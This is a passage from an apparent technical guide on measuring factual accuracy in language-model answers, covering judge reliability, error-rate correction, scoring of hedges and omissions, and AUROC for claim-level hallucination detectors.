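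Reviewing only the disputed labels introduces a bias. When Huang and colleagues reviewed disagreements between their own fact-checker and the labels in SciFact, a set of scientific claims, the checker's estimated accuracy rose from 84.6% to 94.7%. Many of the labels probably were wrong, but this kind of review can only raise the checker's score, because nobody looks for claims where the checker and the label are both wrong. Adjudicators should also review a random sample of agreements.

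Benchmark makers should publish each annotator's label as well as the final one. Researchers can then score a detector separately on unanimous and split decisions. They can also see how much a judge's measured accuracy depends on which annotator it is compared with. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), GPT-5.2 flagged 12 claims that one annotator considered supported. The judges flagged only three to five of the 55 claims that a second annotator considered supported. The two annotators labelled different claims, which may explain some of the difference, but GPT-5.2 also seemed to be stricter about overstatement than the first annotator.

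### Judges with search

SAFE was an early judge that used search. In 2024, its developers found that its verdicts matched crowd workers' labels on 72% of about 16,000 facts from biographies. They then reviewed 100 of the disagreements and sided with SAFE in 76 and with the crowd workers in 19.

Based on these figures, SAFE would be about 93% accurate and the crowd workers about 77% if every label they agreed on was correct. Both estimates are probably too high, because SAFE and the crowd workers could have made the same mistakes. The crowd workers used Wikipedia while SAFE used Google Search, so some disagreements may have come from differences in the evidence. The comparison showed that SAFE could compete with crowd workers on biographies, but not how accurate it would be on harder subjects.

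*How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) describes a weakness in SAFE, which rejected the true claim that Antonio Gasalla had appeared in numerous plays. Several paragraphs of his Wikipedia article supported the claim, but the short search excerpts that SAFE used did not.

SAFE did worse on the research reports used by Huang and colleagues. With GPT-4.1 as its model, it labelled 55.9% of 621 claims correctly. Roughly 60% of the claims were supported, so accepting every claim would have been more accurate. SAFE accepted only 41% of the supported claims.

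DeepFact-Eval, a checker built by Huang and colleagues, reads longer documents and asks follow-up questions about them. It was right on 83.4% of the claims with GPT-4.1 and 87.2% with GPT-5. These scores may be somewhat too high, because the experts consulted DeepFact-Eval's verdicts when they revised the labels.

VeriScore also rejects many true claims. Amatya and colleagues found that, on claims where the two annotators agreed, VeriScore matched the annotators' label 84% of the time. It was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. The error rates it reports are therefore probably too high.

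Judges differ partly because evidence is hard to find. Niwa and colleagues tested six models as judges, giving them either no evidence, the passage used to decide the label, or extracts from up to ten pages. The table gives macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three labels, for prompts that contained only the claim and any evidence. Random guessing would score about 0.31.

| Evidence | GPT-5.1 | Claude Sonnet 5 | Four smaller open models |
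|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.44–0.49 |
| Deciding passage | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.69–0.75 |
| Up to ten pages | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.46–0.62 |

The models perform similarly when they are given the right passage, but the smaller ones do worse than the larger ones when they have to find it. Even the ten-page test is easier than a real search, because the extracts always include the deciding passage if there is one.

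Adding the original question and full answer made the smaller models much worse at labelling claims. One of them, LLM-jp-4, labelled 54% of claims "supported" when given the deciding passage and 93% when also given the answer, despite an instruction not to treat the answer as evidence. Restoring the missing context inside each claim, as described earlier, is safer than giving a judge the whole answer.

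All six models were also less accurate on claims that directly answered the question than on supplementary ones. Sonnet 5's accuracy was 67% on direct answers and 77% on supplementary claims. An average over all claims can hide this gap, because most claims are supplementary.

The wording of the prompt can matter as much as the choice of model. In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), changing the prompt and related settings raised GPT-4o's agreement with reference labels from 63% to 78% on pairs of long factual answers.

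High agreement can also come from leaving out difficult claims. *CAAFC* reports a κ of 0.946 between the majority vote of three human annotators and several language models, but only for verdicts on which the models were unanimous.

### Correcting a measured error rate

If a judge flags 20% of claims, the true share of false claims may be higher or lower, because the judge misses some false claims and flags some true ones. Two quantities describe these mistakes. Sensitivity is the share of false claims that the judge flags, which is the same as recall. Specificity is the share of true claims that it accepts. The observed rate is then:

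observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a judge with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90 flags 20% of claims as false, the actual share of false claims is 0.10/0.70, or 14.3%. Out of 1,000 claims, about 143 are false, and the judge flags 114 of them. It also flags 86 of the 857 true claims, for a total of 200.

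The formula comes from a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply it to language models that act as judges. They estimate each judge's sensitivity and specificity from a calibration sample, a set of items that both people and the judge have labelled.

Suppose this sample contains 100 false claims, of which the judge flags 80, and 100 true claims, of which it accepts 90. The method of Lee and colleagues then gives a 95% confidence interval of about 5% to 22% for the actual rate of false claims. An interval that ignored the judge's mistakes would be much narrower, about 18% to 22%, but would exclude the corrected estimate of 14.3%.

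Most of the uncertainty in this example comes from the specificity. There are six times as many true claims as false ones, so a small change in the false-alarm rate has a large effect on the estimate. A random sample of 200 claims would contain about 171 true and 29 false ones, which here gives a more precise estimate than 100 of each.

Using the 200 human labels directly, without the judge, would be even more precise. For a true rate of 14.3%, the margin of error would be about 5 percentage points, compared with about 7 for the corrected rate from the same random sample. Lee and colleagues found something similar on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two answers is better. None of the seven judges they tested there was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to improve on human labels alone, although GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

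How people choose the calibration sample also matters. Suppose they check 100 claims the judge flagged and 100 it accepted, and find that 65 of the flagged claims and 3 of the accepted ones are false. Sensitivity in this sample is 65/68, or 0.96, and specificity is 97/132, or 0.73. If the judge flags 20% of all claims, the formula with these values gives a rate of false claims of −9%, which is impossible.

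The error arises because flagged claims make up half the sample but a fifth of the full set. The true rate is 0.20 × 0.65 + 0.80 × 0.03, or 15.4%. Amatya and colleagues also used a balanced sample, so VeriScore's 97% and 65% are not its specificity and sensitivity.

The confidence interval also assumes that the claims are independent, but claims from one answer often share an error. Resampling whole answers is a safer way to estimate the uncertainty. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, similarly recommends resampling at the level that matches the design of the evaluation.

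### When the correction fails

The correction still works when one model makes more errors than another, as long as the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity for both. If these differ, the correction can create a false difference between the models. Suppose 14.3% of each model's claims are false, and the judge's specificity is 0.90 for model A but 0.85 for model B, perhaps because B writes in a less familiar style. The judge would flag 24.3% of B's claims. Correcting that figure with A's specificity would give B an error rate of 20.4%, about six percentage points too high.

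Fiedler found larger differences on multiple-choice biology questions from MMLU-Pro. He measured the judge's quality by J = sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is the denominator of the correction formula. With Mistral Large as the judge, J was 0.09 for answers by Gemma 3 and 0.38 for answers by Qwen 2.5. In one comparison, applying the same correction to both models gave a confident result in the wrong direction. These were not long answers, so the differences may be smaller for claims in biographies or medical advice.

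A low J causes problems even for a single model, because the formula then divides by a very small number and small errors in sensitivity or specificity can change the result greatly. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between the models, with confidence intervals for both. If the interval for the difference includes zero, that alone does not justify using the same correction, because a small sample can easily miss a real difference.

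An alternative called PPI++ starts with human labels for each model's own answers and uses the judge's verdicts to reduce the uncertainty. In Fiedler's simulations, it was more stable when J was low or varied between models, but it requires people to label a sample of every model's answers.

Neither method can correct mistakes in the human labels, which both treat as the truth. They also correct only the overall rate, so in the 1,000-claim example, 86 true claims would still be labelled false and 29 false claims would still be labelled true, with no way to tell which. A benchmark for detectors therefore needs human-checked labels for the claims in its test set, though a judge can save annotators time by finding the evidence.

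## Scoring hedges, omissions and whole answers

Labels alone do not give an answer a score. A benchmark also needs rules for the claims a model hedges and the facts it leaves out. Of the ten claims about Ottilie Brandvik, six are plain and true, two are plain and false, and two contain "probably", one of them true and one false. Three simple rules treat the hedges differently:

| Rule | Score as written | Score if the model hedged all ten claims |
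|---|---|---|
| Ignore the hedges | 7/10 | 7/10 |
| Leave out hedged claims | 6/8 | no score |
| Never count a hedged claim as false | 8/10 | 10/10 |

If a benchmark ignores hedges, "She probably spent her last years in Copenhagen", if false, lowers the model's score as much as the same sentence without "probably", so the model isn't rewarded for signaling uncertainty. Excluding hedged claims from the score avoids this problem, but a model could then hedge everything except its safest claim and score 1/1.

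The rule that never counts a hedged claim as false is even easier to exploit. Adding "probably" to all ten claims gives a perfect score, although three of them are false, and would do the same if all ten were false.

### Scoring by confidence

A better approach is to treat the wording as a statement of confidence and penalize the model by how far that confidence is from the truth. Suppose a plain claim expresses 95% confidence and "probably" expresses 60%. The Brier score is the mean squared error of these confidences:

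Brier score = the average of (c − y)²

Here c is the confidence in a claim, and y is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better. A plain true claim scores 0.0025, a plain false one 0.9025, a hedged true one 0.16 and a hedged false one 0.36. The Brandvik answer averages 0.234.

If the model had also hedged its two plain false claims, about the symphonies and the music prize, its score would improve to 0.126. If it had hedged all ten claims, it would score 0.220. That is much worse than the score with well-placed hedges, but still better than the original answer's, because the two confident errors worsen that score so much.

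The Brier score combines calibration with discrimination, which here means how well the wording separates true claims from false ones. To see each part, group the claims by wording. Let cₖ be the confidence that group k expresses, oₖ the share of its claims that are true, and o the share of all claims that are true. Then:

Brier score = average of (cₖ − oₖ)² − average of (oₖ − o)² + o(1 − o)

Each average weights a group by its number of claims. The first term is the calibration error and the second is discrimination. The last term depends only on how many claims are true and is 0.21 for this answer.

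| Version of the answer | Calibration error | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| As written | 0.034 | 0.010 | 0.234 |
| Two plain false claims hedged as well | 0.051 | 0.135 | 0.126 |
| All ten claims hedged | 0.010 | 0 | 0.220 |

A benchmark that reports only calibration error would rank the version that hedges every claim highest and the version most helpful to a reader lowest. When every claim contains "probably", the reader learns that the answer is somewhat unreliable but not which parts to check.

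Expressing 70% confidence in every claim gets a Brier score of 0.21 here, the best that blanket hedging can do. Benchmark makers should publish this baseline beside the score. The original answer scores worse than the baseline, so a reader who took its wording literally would be worse off than one who gave every claim a 70% chance.

### Turning words into probabilities

The figure of 60% for "probably" was an assumption, and someone else might choose 50% or 80%. The choice affects the scores:

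| Confidence assigned to "probably" | As written | Two plain false claims hedged as well | All ten hedged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.232 | 0.102 | 0.250 |
| 60% | 0.234 | 0.126 | 0.220 |
| 80% | 0.250 | 0.198 | 0.220 |

Selective hedging is best in every row, but the original answer beats blanket hedging only if "probably" is taken to mean 50%. When a benchmark compares models that word their answers differently, their ranking could easily depend on the probability assigned to a word like this.

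One way to assign a probability to a hedge is to use the model's own record. If 80% of its "probably" claims are true, "probably" gets 0.80. This works for interpreting one model but not for a benchmark, because it makes every model look calibrated. A model that wrote "almost certainly" before claims that were true half the time would get 0.50 for that phrase and no penalty for misleading readers.

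It is better to ask readers what probability they think each hedging phrase expresses, because the benchmark can then penalize a model whose wording misleads them. Readers will disagree, so the benchmark's designers should set the probabilities before testing any models and report how the ranking changes when those probabilities vary within a reasonable range.

Another option is to rank claims by the model's own wording, treating each hedged claim as more suspect than each plain one, and calculate the AUROC of that ranking. The original Brandvik answer gets 0.60, the version with the two extra hedges gets 0.93, and blanket hedging gets 0.50, the chance score. This measure doesn't require assigning a probability to "probably", but it can't detect a model that is overconfident throughout. It is useful alongside the Brier score.

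Models could also state their own confidence as a number. According to *UNCLE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the 2024 paper *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* had models express different levels of confidence in statements as they wrote them, as in "I am 70% sure". Numbers remove the need to interpret words, but Kalai and colleagues point out that they can produce unnatural sentences, such as one giving 1/365 certainty that somebody's birthday is 7 March.

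If an answer opens with a general disclaimer such as "Some of these details may be wrong", it is better to record the disclaimer separately and leave the confidence in each claim unchanged. Applying the hedge to every claim would give the model credit for a blanket warning that doesn't help the reader decide what to check.

### Matching the facts or matching the model

A hedge can be appropriate because it warns readers about a false claim or because it reflects the model's uncertainty. Suppose a model names Brandvik's sister as the librettist in only two of five repeated answers. Its "probably" reflects uncertainty, even though the claim is true. If it writes "three symphonies" in all five answers, the unhedged wording reflects its confidence, even though the claim is false.

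In 2024, Gal Yona and colleagues compared how decisively a model words a claim with how consistently it makes the same claim when sampled again. This comparison suits developers who want a model to report its own uncertainty. Readers also need a test of whether the claims are correct, because a model can report its uncertainty accurately and still be wrong.

UNCLE compares the hedging in a model's long answers with a measure of that model's knowledge. It has about 4,000 long-answer questions and over 20,000 short-answer ones, on people, companies, films, astronomical objects and diseases. Each long-answer question lists the facts to cover, such as the director, producer, cast and release date of *The Godfather*. Without such a list, one model might hedge about the plot and another about the awards, and their scores would be hard to compare.

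To decide whether a model knows a fact, Yang and colleagues ask it the matching short question five times. If none of the replies is right, the fact counts as unknown. They then ask the long question, with an instruction to express uncertainty about anything the model is unsure of. GPT-4o marks each fact in the answer as correct, incorrect or uncertain. Four of the resulting measures are:

- Uncertain accuracy: the share of hedged facts that are unknown to the model.
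- Unknown-to-uncertain rate: the share of unknown facts that the model hedges.
- Known-to-correct rate: the share of known facts that it states correctly.
- Expression accuracy: the share of all facts that are either known and stated correctly, or unknown and hedged.

Yang and colleagues tested ten models from before 2025, including GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3. In long answers, the models hedged only 1% to 6% of the facts they did not know and correctly stated 79% to 96% of the facts they did know. The open models hedged more accurately, with 37% to 58% of their hedges on unknown facts, compared with 8% to 32% for the closed models. One passage in the paper has this comparison reversed, but the results table clearly shows that the open models were more accurate.

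These results show a serious failure to express uncertainty, though newer models may behave differently. They also show that expression accuracy is a poor summary, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 72% on it while hedging only 1% of what it did not know. Its other figures imply that it knew about 75% of the facts, so nearly all of its score came from knowledge rather than hedging.

UNCLE's definition of "known" is also generous, and it mixes whether the model is right with how sure it is. If a model gives the right answer once in five attempts, UNCLE counts the fact as known and treats a hedge as misplaced. If the model gives the same wrong answer all five times, UNCLE counts the fact as unknown and treats a hedge as the right response, although repeated sampling shows no doubt.

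Yang and colleagues also tried to teach models to hedge, training them first on examples of appropriate hedging and then on pairs of better and worse answers. The table gives their results for long answers by Llama-3-8B.

| Method | Unknown facts hedged | Known facts stated correctly | Expression accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 1.1% | 81.6% | 50.7% |
| Ten examples in the prompt | 12.5% | 75.8% | 51.5% |
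| Training on short answers | 13.4% | 73.7% | 50.5% |
| Training on long answers | 40.7% | 57.6% | 51.1% |
| Training on a mixture | 34.2% | 65.7% | 53.6% |

Training on long answers made the model hedge far more of what it did not know, but the share of known facts it stated correctly fell by 24 percentage points. As a result, expression accuracy barely changed. A hospital and a quiz team would probably weigh these two effects differently, so a benchmark should report both rates.

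These experiments also produced nearly blanket hedging. On short questions, Llama-3-8B, when prompted with pairs of plain and hedged answers, hedged 92% of unknown facts but correctly stated only 14% of known ones.

### Why grading rewards guessing

Models may hedge so little partly because of binary grading, which Kalai and colleagues blame for much hallucination. Only a correct answer earns a point, so a guess with probability p of being right has an expected score of p, while abstaining scores 0.

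Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine used binary grading. The exception, WildBench, uses a scale of 1 to 10. Its instructions suggest that "I don't know" may still score below a fair answer that contains hallucinations.

Their proposal is to penalize errors according to a stated confidence threshold, t. A correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and an error costs t/(1 − t). The expected score for answering is then:

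p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero exactly when p is greater than t, so a model should answer only if its confidence exceeds the threshold. The penalty is 1 for t = 0.5, 3 for t = 0.75 and 9 for t = 0.9. (The 2025 paper gives 2 for t = 0.75, which does not fit its own formula.)

The question states the threshold because the model would otherwise have no information about whether the test penalizes errors. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the peer-reviewed version of the argument, uses the term "open rubric" for scoring rules stated in the question. Instead of penalizing errors, an open rubric can give t points for abstaining and 0 for an error, which creates the same incentive.

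They tested the idea on the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They also tried a simple method for reducing hallucination, in which the model generates two answers, checks whether they are consistent, and abstains if they are not. Under ordinary grading, this method reduced errors but lowered accuracy, so a developer optimizing for accuracy would reject it. With the rubric in the prompt, it outscored the unmodified model at every penalty they tried. At a penalty of zero, where the model must always answer, they changed the method to choose the better of the two answers.

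At penalties of 3 and 9, all four unmodified models had negative scores, so they would have scored higher by answering "I don't know" to every question.

### Objections to penalizing errors

Too strong a penalty favours models that hardly answer anything. IBM quotes Kate Soule, a director who works on its Granite models, as saying that a model that always answers "I don't know" is not very useful either. The penalty formula only partly addresses this. A model that answers nothing scores 0, which is below any positive score but above the scores of all four unmodified models at the higher penalties. Reporting the share of questions each model answered makes it clear when a model ranks high because it rarely answers.

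The threshold is also arbitrary. A made-up expansion of an acronym does less harm than a made-up weight limit for a lift, so no single penalty suits both. Kalai and colleagues accept this, but argue that a stated threshold is at least fair, even if it is picked at random. Testing several thresholds shows whether a model adjusts its behaviour to the stakes.

A harder problem is that users rarely state a threshold. A model may abstain when a prompt says that an error loses 3 points, yet still guess when someone asks about a medicine. Open rubrics test whether the model can control its guessing, but a benchmark of ordinary questions is still needed to test whether it does so unprompted.

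The SimpleQA experiment also leaves open how much of today's hallucination comes from grading. It shows that changing the score can reverse a developer's choice between two methods, but not that developers would train better models if the leaderboards changed. This seems plausible, since developers compete on benchmark scores, but it would be hard to test from outside a company.

Soule also expects some hallucinations to remain whatever the benchmarks reward, and wants separate checks on whether the evidence supports each statement. In OpenAI's summary of their work, Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when uncertain. Both can be right, because abstaining prevents errors where the model is uncertain, and an outside check can also catch errors in its confident statements.

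### Thresholds for answers with many claims

Most of this argument concerns questions with one answer. The 2025 paper suggests that a biography containing any falsehood could count as an error, but says that degrees of hallucination would be more natural. The 2026 paper deliberately avoids the difficulties of responses with several vague claims.

The any-error rule is unreasonably strict when combined with a confidence threshold. Suppose a model assigns a 99% probability to each of 30 claims, and the errors are independent. The probability that all 30 are true is 0.99³⁰, or 74%. With t = 0.75, the model should withhold the whole answer, even though the expected number of errors is only 0.3.

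Applying the penalty to each claim works better. If hedged claims count as abstentions, the Brandvik answer has six correct claims and two errors. It scores 6 − 2 = 4 at t = 0.5, 6 − 6 = 0 at t = 0.75 and 6 − 18 = −12 at t = 0.9. Hedging all ten claims always scores 0, so the model can't get a perfect score by adding "probably" everywhere. However, a useful hedged claim also scores 0. Benchmark designers who want to credit such claims can use the Brier score alongside this one.

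Adding up scores over all claims creates a new incentive to write more of them. Each safe, trivial statement adds a point, so "Brandvik was a person" would help offset the penalty for an invented prize. Dividing by the number of claims removes this incentive, but a model can then score 1 by making a single safe claim. Asking every model for the same list of facts, as UNCLE does, avoids both problems because omitted facts are then easy to detect.

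When one error leads to several false claims, an answer can lose points for each of them. At t = 0.75, an answer that invents a prize for the composer from Lyon would lose 9 points across three claims, or 3 points if the scorer uses the "depends on" column described earlier.

### AA-Omniscience

Some public rankings already penalize errors. In 2025, Artificial Analysis, a company that compares language models, introduced an index for AA-Omniscience, its test of short factual questions. The index gives +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention, then scales the average to run from −100 to 100. This penalty corresponds to a confidence threshold of 50%, above which answering has a higher expected score than abstaining.

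AA-Omniscience also reports a hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model did not answer correctly. It shows how often the model guesses wrongly instead of abstaining. The rate is easy to misread as the share of all answers that are wrong.

In May 2026, the website Live in the Future reported an accuracy of 57% and a hallucination rate of 86% for GPT-5.5. It divided the second figure by the first to get about 1.5 wrong answers for every correct one. That can't be right, because the two percentages add up to more than 100% and so can't both be shares of the whole test. On the definition above, the hallucination rate applies only to the 43% of questions that the model didn't answer correctly. It gave wrong answers to 86% of those, or 37% of the total, which makes about 0.65 wrong answers for every correct one and an index of about 20.

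A model that makes fewer errors can also have a higher hallucination rate. Suppose one model answers 90% of questions correctly and the rest wrongly. Its hallucination rate is 100%, but it makes 10 errors per 100 questions. Another model answers 20% correctly, answers 40% wrongly and abstains on 40%. Its hallucination rate is 50%, but it makes 40 errors per 100 questions. Someone choosing a model needs the number of errors per question as well as the rate.

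AA-Omniscience is a good check on guessing, but it grades single answers, so it can't show whether a model that abstains on a short question would also hedge the same fact in the middle of a biography. On UNCLE's questions, models often treated the two cases differently.

### How confident chatbots sound

For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in October 2026, staff at the UK fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. They scored the answers on five criteria. One, transparency, includes whether the chatbot communicates uncertainty and acknowledges its limitations.

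Many of the answers were accurate, and none repeated the core misinformation connected with the more sensitive civic questions. The errors often involved information that had changed. TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news report on the findings, describes several cases involving the five chatbots, which were ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok:

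- On 15 September, DeepSeek named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had replaced him in July.
- Gemini and Claude sometimes gave £8.86 as the weekly payment to asylum seekers, a rate that had changed to £9.95 in June 2025.
- Several chatbots correctly dated England's last major football trophy to 2025 on some days and wrongly to 2022 on others.
- Gemini gave the number of people who had arrived in small boats in the first half of 2026 as 12,210. It had subtracted July's arrivals from a total that included 1 August.

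Full Fact's chief executive, Chris Morris, told reporters that answers came in the same confident tone whether they were right, out of date or about something that had not happened yet. This fits UNCLE's finding that models rarely hedge when they lack the relevant knowledge. But 22 questions, asked repeatedly, are too few to estimate how often models fail to hedge, and the daily answers to one question are not independent.

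The football answers contradicted one another, as did DeepSeek-V3's guesses at Kalai's birthday, so a benchmark should score the hedges in each answer separately from the consistency between answers.

Even a well-placed hedge helps only if readers notice it. Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* cites the second International AI Safety Report, which found that people tend to follow incorrect advice from automated systems, partly because they overlook signs of error. So a high score for hedging is not evidence that readers will make fewer mistakes.

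Full Fact also found harmful omissions. Several chatbots described rules that applied in one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. A hedge would not have fixed these answers, because they needed to say which country the rule covered.

### Coverage and F1@K

An answer can avoid most errors by leaving things out. The metric F1@K, which came with the LongFact prompts in 2024, combines accuracy with a target for length. Let S be the number of supported claims, N the number of unsupported ones, and K the number of supported claims a reader would want. Then:

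- Precision: P = S/(S + N)
- Recall: R = S/K, or 1 if S is greater than K
- F1@K = 2PR/(P + R), or 0 if S is 0

The choice of K can reverse a comparison. In the table, the hedges in the Brandvik answer are ignored.

| Answer | Precision | Recall at K = 20 | F1@20 | F1@5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 true claims, none false | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| 20 true claims, 5 false | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
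| Brandvik: 7 true, 3 false | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.82 |

The long answer with five errors scores more than twice as high as the short answer with none when K = 20, but it scores lower when K = 5. Either result can be reasonable, depending on whether the user asked for a full biography or a brief introduction. K has to suit the question. If someone asks only when *The Salt Road* opened, the single correct claim "1909" scores 0.10 at K = 20.

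F1@K also rewards guessing when an answer is short. As long as S is no greater than K, the formula simplifies to:

F1@K = 2S/(S + N + K)

Each new claim adds 1 to the denominator, and a true one also adds 2 to the numerator. Adding a claim therefore raises the expected score whenever the claim's chance of being true is more than half the current score. For the answer with five true claims, that threshold is 20%, so a model could improve its expected F1@20 by adding claims that are wrong three times out of four.

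Until an answer contains K true claims, adding a claim raises the expected F1@K if its chance of being true is more than half the current score. Since F1@K cannot exceed 1, this threshold is never above 50%. Once the answer has K true claims, a new claim helps only if its chance of being true is greater than the current precision. A benchmark that adopted F1@K to discourage omissions would therefore bring back some of the guessing that Kalai and colleagues want to remove. Reporting precision and the number of false claims alongside F1@K would at least make that guessing visible.

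Another weakness is that F1@K counts how many true claims an answer makes without checking which ones. Twenty true statements about the street where Brandvik was born would get full recall. Removing trivial claims helps, but the metric still has no list of what the answer should cover.

### Weighting by importance

Weights let a few central facts count for more than many minor ones. For Brandvik, suppose the number of symphonies and the date of the opera each have a weight of 3, and everything else has a weight of 1. The share of true claims, ignoring hedges, falls from 0.70 to 9/14, or 0.64. If her place of birth, year of birth and year of death each get a weight of 3 instead, the share rises to 13/16, or 0.81. Benchmark makers should therefore set the weights before seeing any answers. Otherwise they could, even unintentionally, choose weights that favour a particular model.

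The GAMUT benchmark sets the weights separately for each question. Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind TRIVIA+, built it at Meta and describe it in *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation*. Its 1,813 questions refer to photographs, most of them taken with smart glasses. One question asks what a dish is, what goes into it and how to prepare it. Each question has a checklist of what a complete answer should contain, with about 15 items on average.

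The items fall into three tiers. "Answer-critical" items are essential, "valuable" ones improve the answer, and "context" ones provide background. The tiers carry 60%, 30% and 10% of the score, however many items each contains, so a long list of background details can't outweigh a few essential facts.

Many questions have more than one complete answer. If someone asks which dishes use an ingredient, two people could name different dishes and both be right. GAMUT first describes such a list as flexible, then uses fixed rules to convert it into simple checks. For example, a list of seven essential dishes becomes one "answer-critical" check for naming at least two, plus a "valuable" check for each of the seven. If order matters, as in a recipe, GAMUT also checks that the steps are in the right sequence. Only 2% of GAMUT's questions need nothing more than separate facts.

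A language model judges whether an answer meets, partly meets, misses or contradicts each check. The score for a tier is:

s = (M + 0.5P − 2C)/(M + P + S + 2C)

M, P, S and C are the numbers of checks met, partly met, missed and contradicted. An answer that meets four of the six checks in a tier scores 4/6, or 0.67, if it misses the other two, and (4 − 4)/(4 + 4), or 0, if it contradicts them. A model typically needs about 65% to 75% confidence in a fact to gain from stating it, a much higher threshold than in F1@K.

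The table shows results, in percent, for five of the 14 models the GAMUT team tested. Checks that an answer partly met make up the remaining percentage.

| Model | GAMUT score | Met | Missed | Contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.7 | 55.2 | 29.2 | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 53.1 | 45.3 | 38.6 | 2.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50.5 | 49.2 | 32.6 | 5.2 |
| GPT-4o | 34.2 | 29.7 | 54.3 | 3.4 |
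| Qwen3-VL 235B | 33.0 | 39.4 | 39.8 | 8.7 |

All five models missed far more checks than they contradicted, so a benchmark that measured only false claims would not detect most of the problems in these answers. The penalty for contradictions also affects the ranking. Claude Opus 4.8 scored higher than Opus 4.6 despite meeting fewer checks, because it contradicted half as many. GPT-4o narrowly beat Qwen3-VL for much the same reason.

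The models left out some information because they failed to recognize the object in the photograph. When Chen and colleagues rewrote the questions to name it, Gemini's score rose to 73.7% and GPT-4o's to 56.5%. This text-only version is more relevant for comparing written answers.

Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked first and was also the main judge. Claude Opus 4.8 produced the same ranking as judge, so Gemini's grading doesn't seem biased towards its own answers. But Gemini also proposed the questions and drafted the checklists, which people then revised. The checklists may therefore reflect what Gemini tends to include in an answer, and changing the judge would not correct for that because every judge uses the same checklists. Building some checklists from another model's drafts, or without a model's help, would test this.

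GAMUT penalizes a false statement only if it contradicts a checklist item, so it does not replace labels on individual claims. A model could invent a music prize for Brandvik without losing points if no item mentioned prizes. None of GAMUT's four verdicts is for hedges. A benchmark for mixed answers could use a checklist like GAMUT's to find omissions, and check every claim in the answer to find inventions.

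### From one answer to a benchmark score

The last choice is how to combine scores from several answers. Suppose one answer has five claims, all true, and another has 45, of which nine are false. Averaging the two answers' shares of true claims gives (100% + 80%)/2, or 90%. Pooling the claims gives 41/50, or 82%. The average describes the typical answer, while the pooled figure shows how likely a randomly chosen claim is to be true. Long answers count for more in the pooled figure, so a model that writes more can look worse even if it is just as accurate on each topic.

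A single combined score also hides the choices behind it. Benchmark makers can publish each claim's label, hedge and weight, along with the checklist items the answer missed. Anyone who wants a stricter penalty or a different meaning for "probably" can then recalculate the scores without labelling the answers again. Any headline table should show at least the number of false unhedged claims per answer, the Brier score next to its baseline, and the share of essential facts covered. A model that hedges everything, says very little or pads its answers will do badly on at least one measure.

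## Scoring a detector on mixed answers

Suppose a benchmark contains two answers with ten claims each. Answer A has nine true claims and one false one, and a detector gives all ten a suspicion score of 0.1. Answer B has one true claim and nine false ones, and the detector gives all ten 0.9. Pairing each false claim with each true one gives 100 pairs. In 81 of these, a false claim from B outranks a true claim from A. In 18, both claims come from the same answer and tie, so each counts as half. In the last pair, the false claim from A ranks below the true claim from B. The AUROC is (81 + 9)/100, or 0.90.

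If the AUROC compares only claims from the same answer, it is 0.50, because every pair is a tie. The detector identifies the bad answer but does no better than chance at finding the one error in answer A.

### Pooled and within-answer AUROC

Pooled AUROC (0.90 in this example) compares claims across all the answers, while within-answer AUROC (0.50) compares only claims from the same answer. Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, call the pooled score macro-AUROC and the within-answer score micro-AUROC. These names are easy to mix up because elsewhere in machine learning "macro" usually means scoring each group separately and "micro" means pooling everything.

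In a large benchmark, pooled AUROC depends very little on comparisons within answers. If 200 answers all have the same numbers of true and false claims, only one true-false pair in 200 comes from a single answer. When answers about obscure people contain more false claims, a detector can rank many of the other pairs correctly by giving high scores to every claim about an obscure person and low scores to every claim about a famous one. Researchers can check for this by replacing each claim's score with the average score for its answer and recalculating the pooled AUROC. If the result hardly changes, the detector is mostly ranking answers.

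Conversely, a detector can rank claims well within each answer but poorly across answers. Suppose another detector gives 0.6 to A's true claims, 0.7 to its false one, 0.1 to B's true claim and 0.2 to its false ones. Its within-answer AUROC is 1, but its pooled AUROC is only 0.19. It would work very well for highlighting the most doubtful claim in each answer, but a system that used one threshold for all answers would delete A's true claims before B's false ones.

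Answers in which every claim has the same label contribute no pairs to the within-answer figure, so a benchmark should report how many answers remain. The figure also depends on whether it is averaged over answers or over pairs. Suppose one answer has one false claim and nine true ones, with an AUROC of 1, and another has five of each, with an AUROC of 0.60. The average over answers is 0.80, but the average over their 34 pairs is 0.71. Averaging over answers is the better default, because it stops a few very bad answers from dominating the result.

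### When few claims are false

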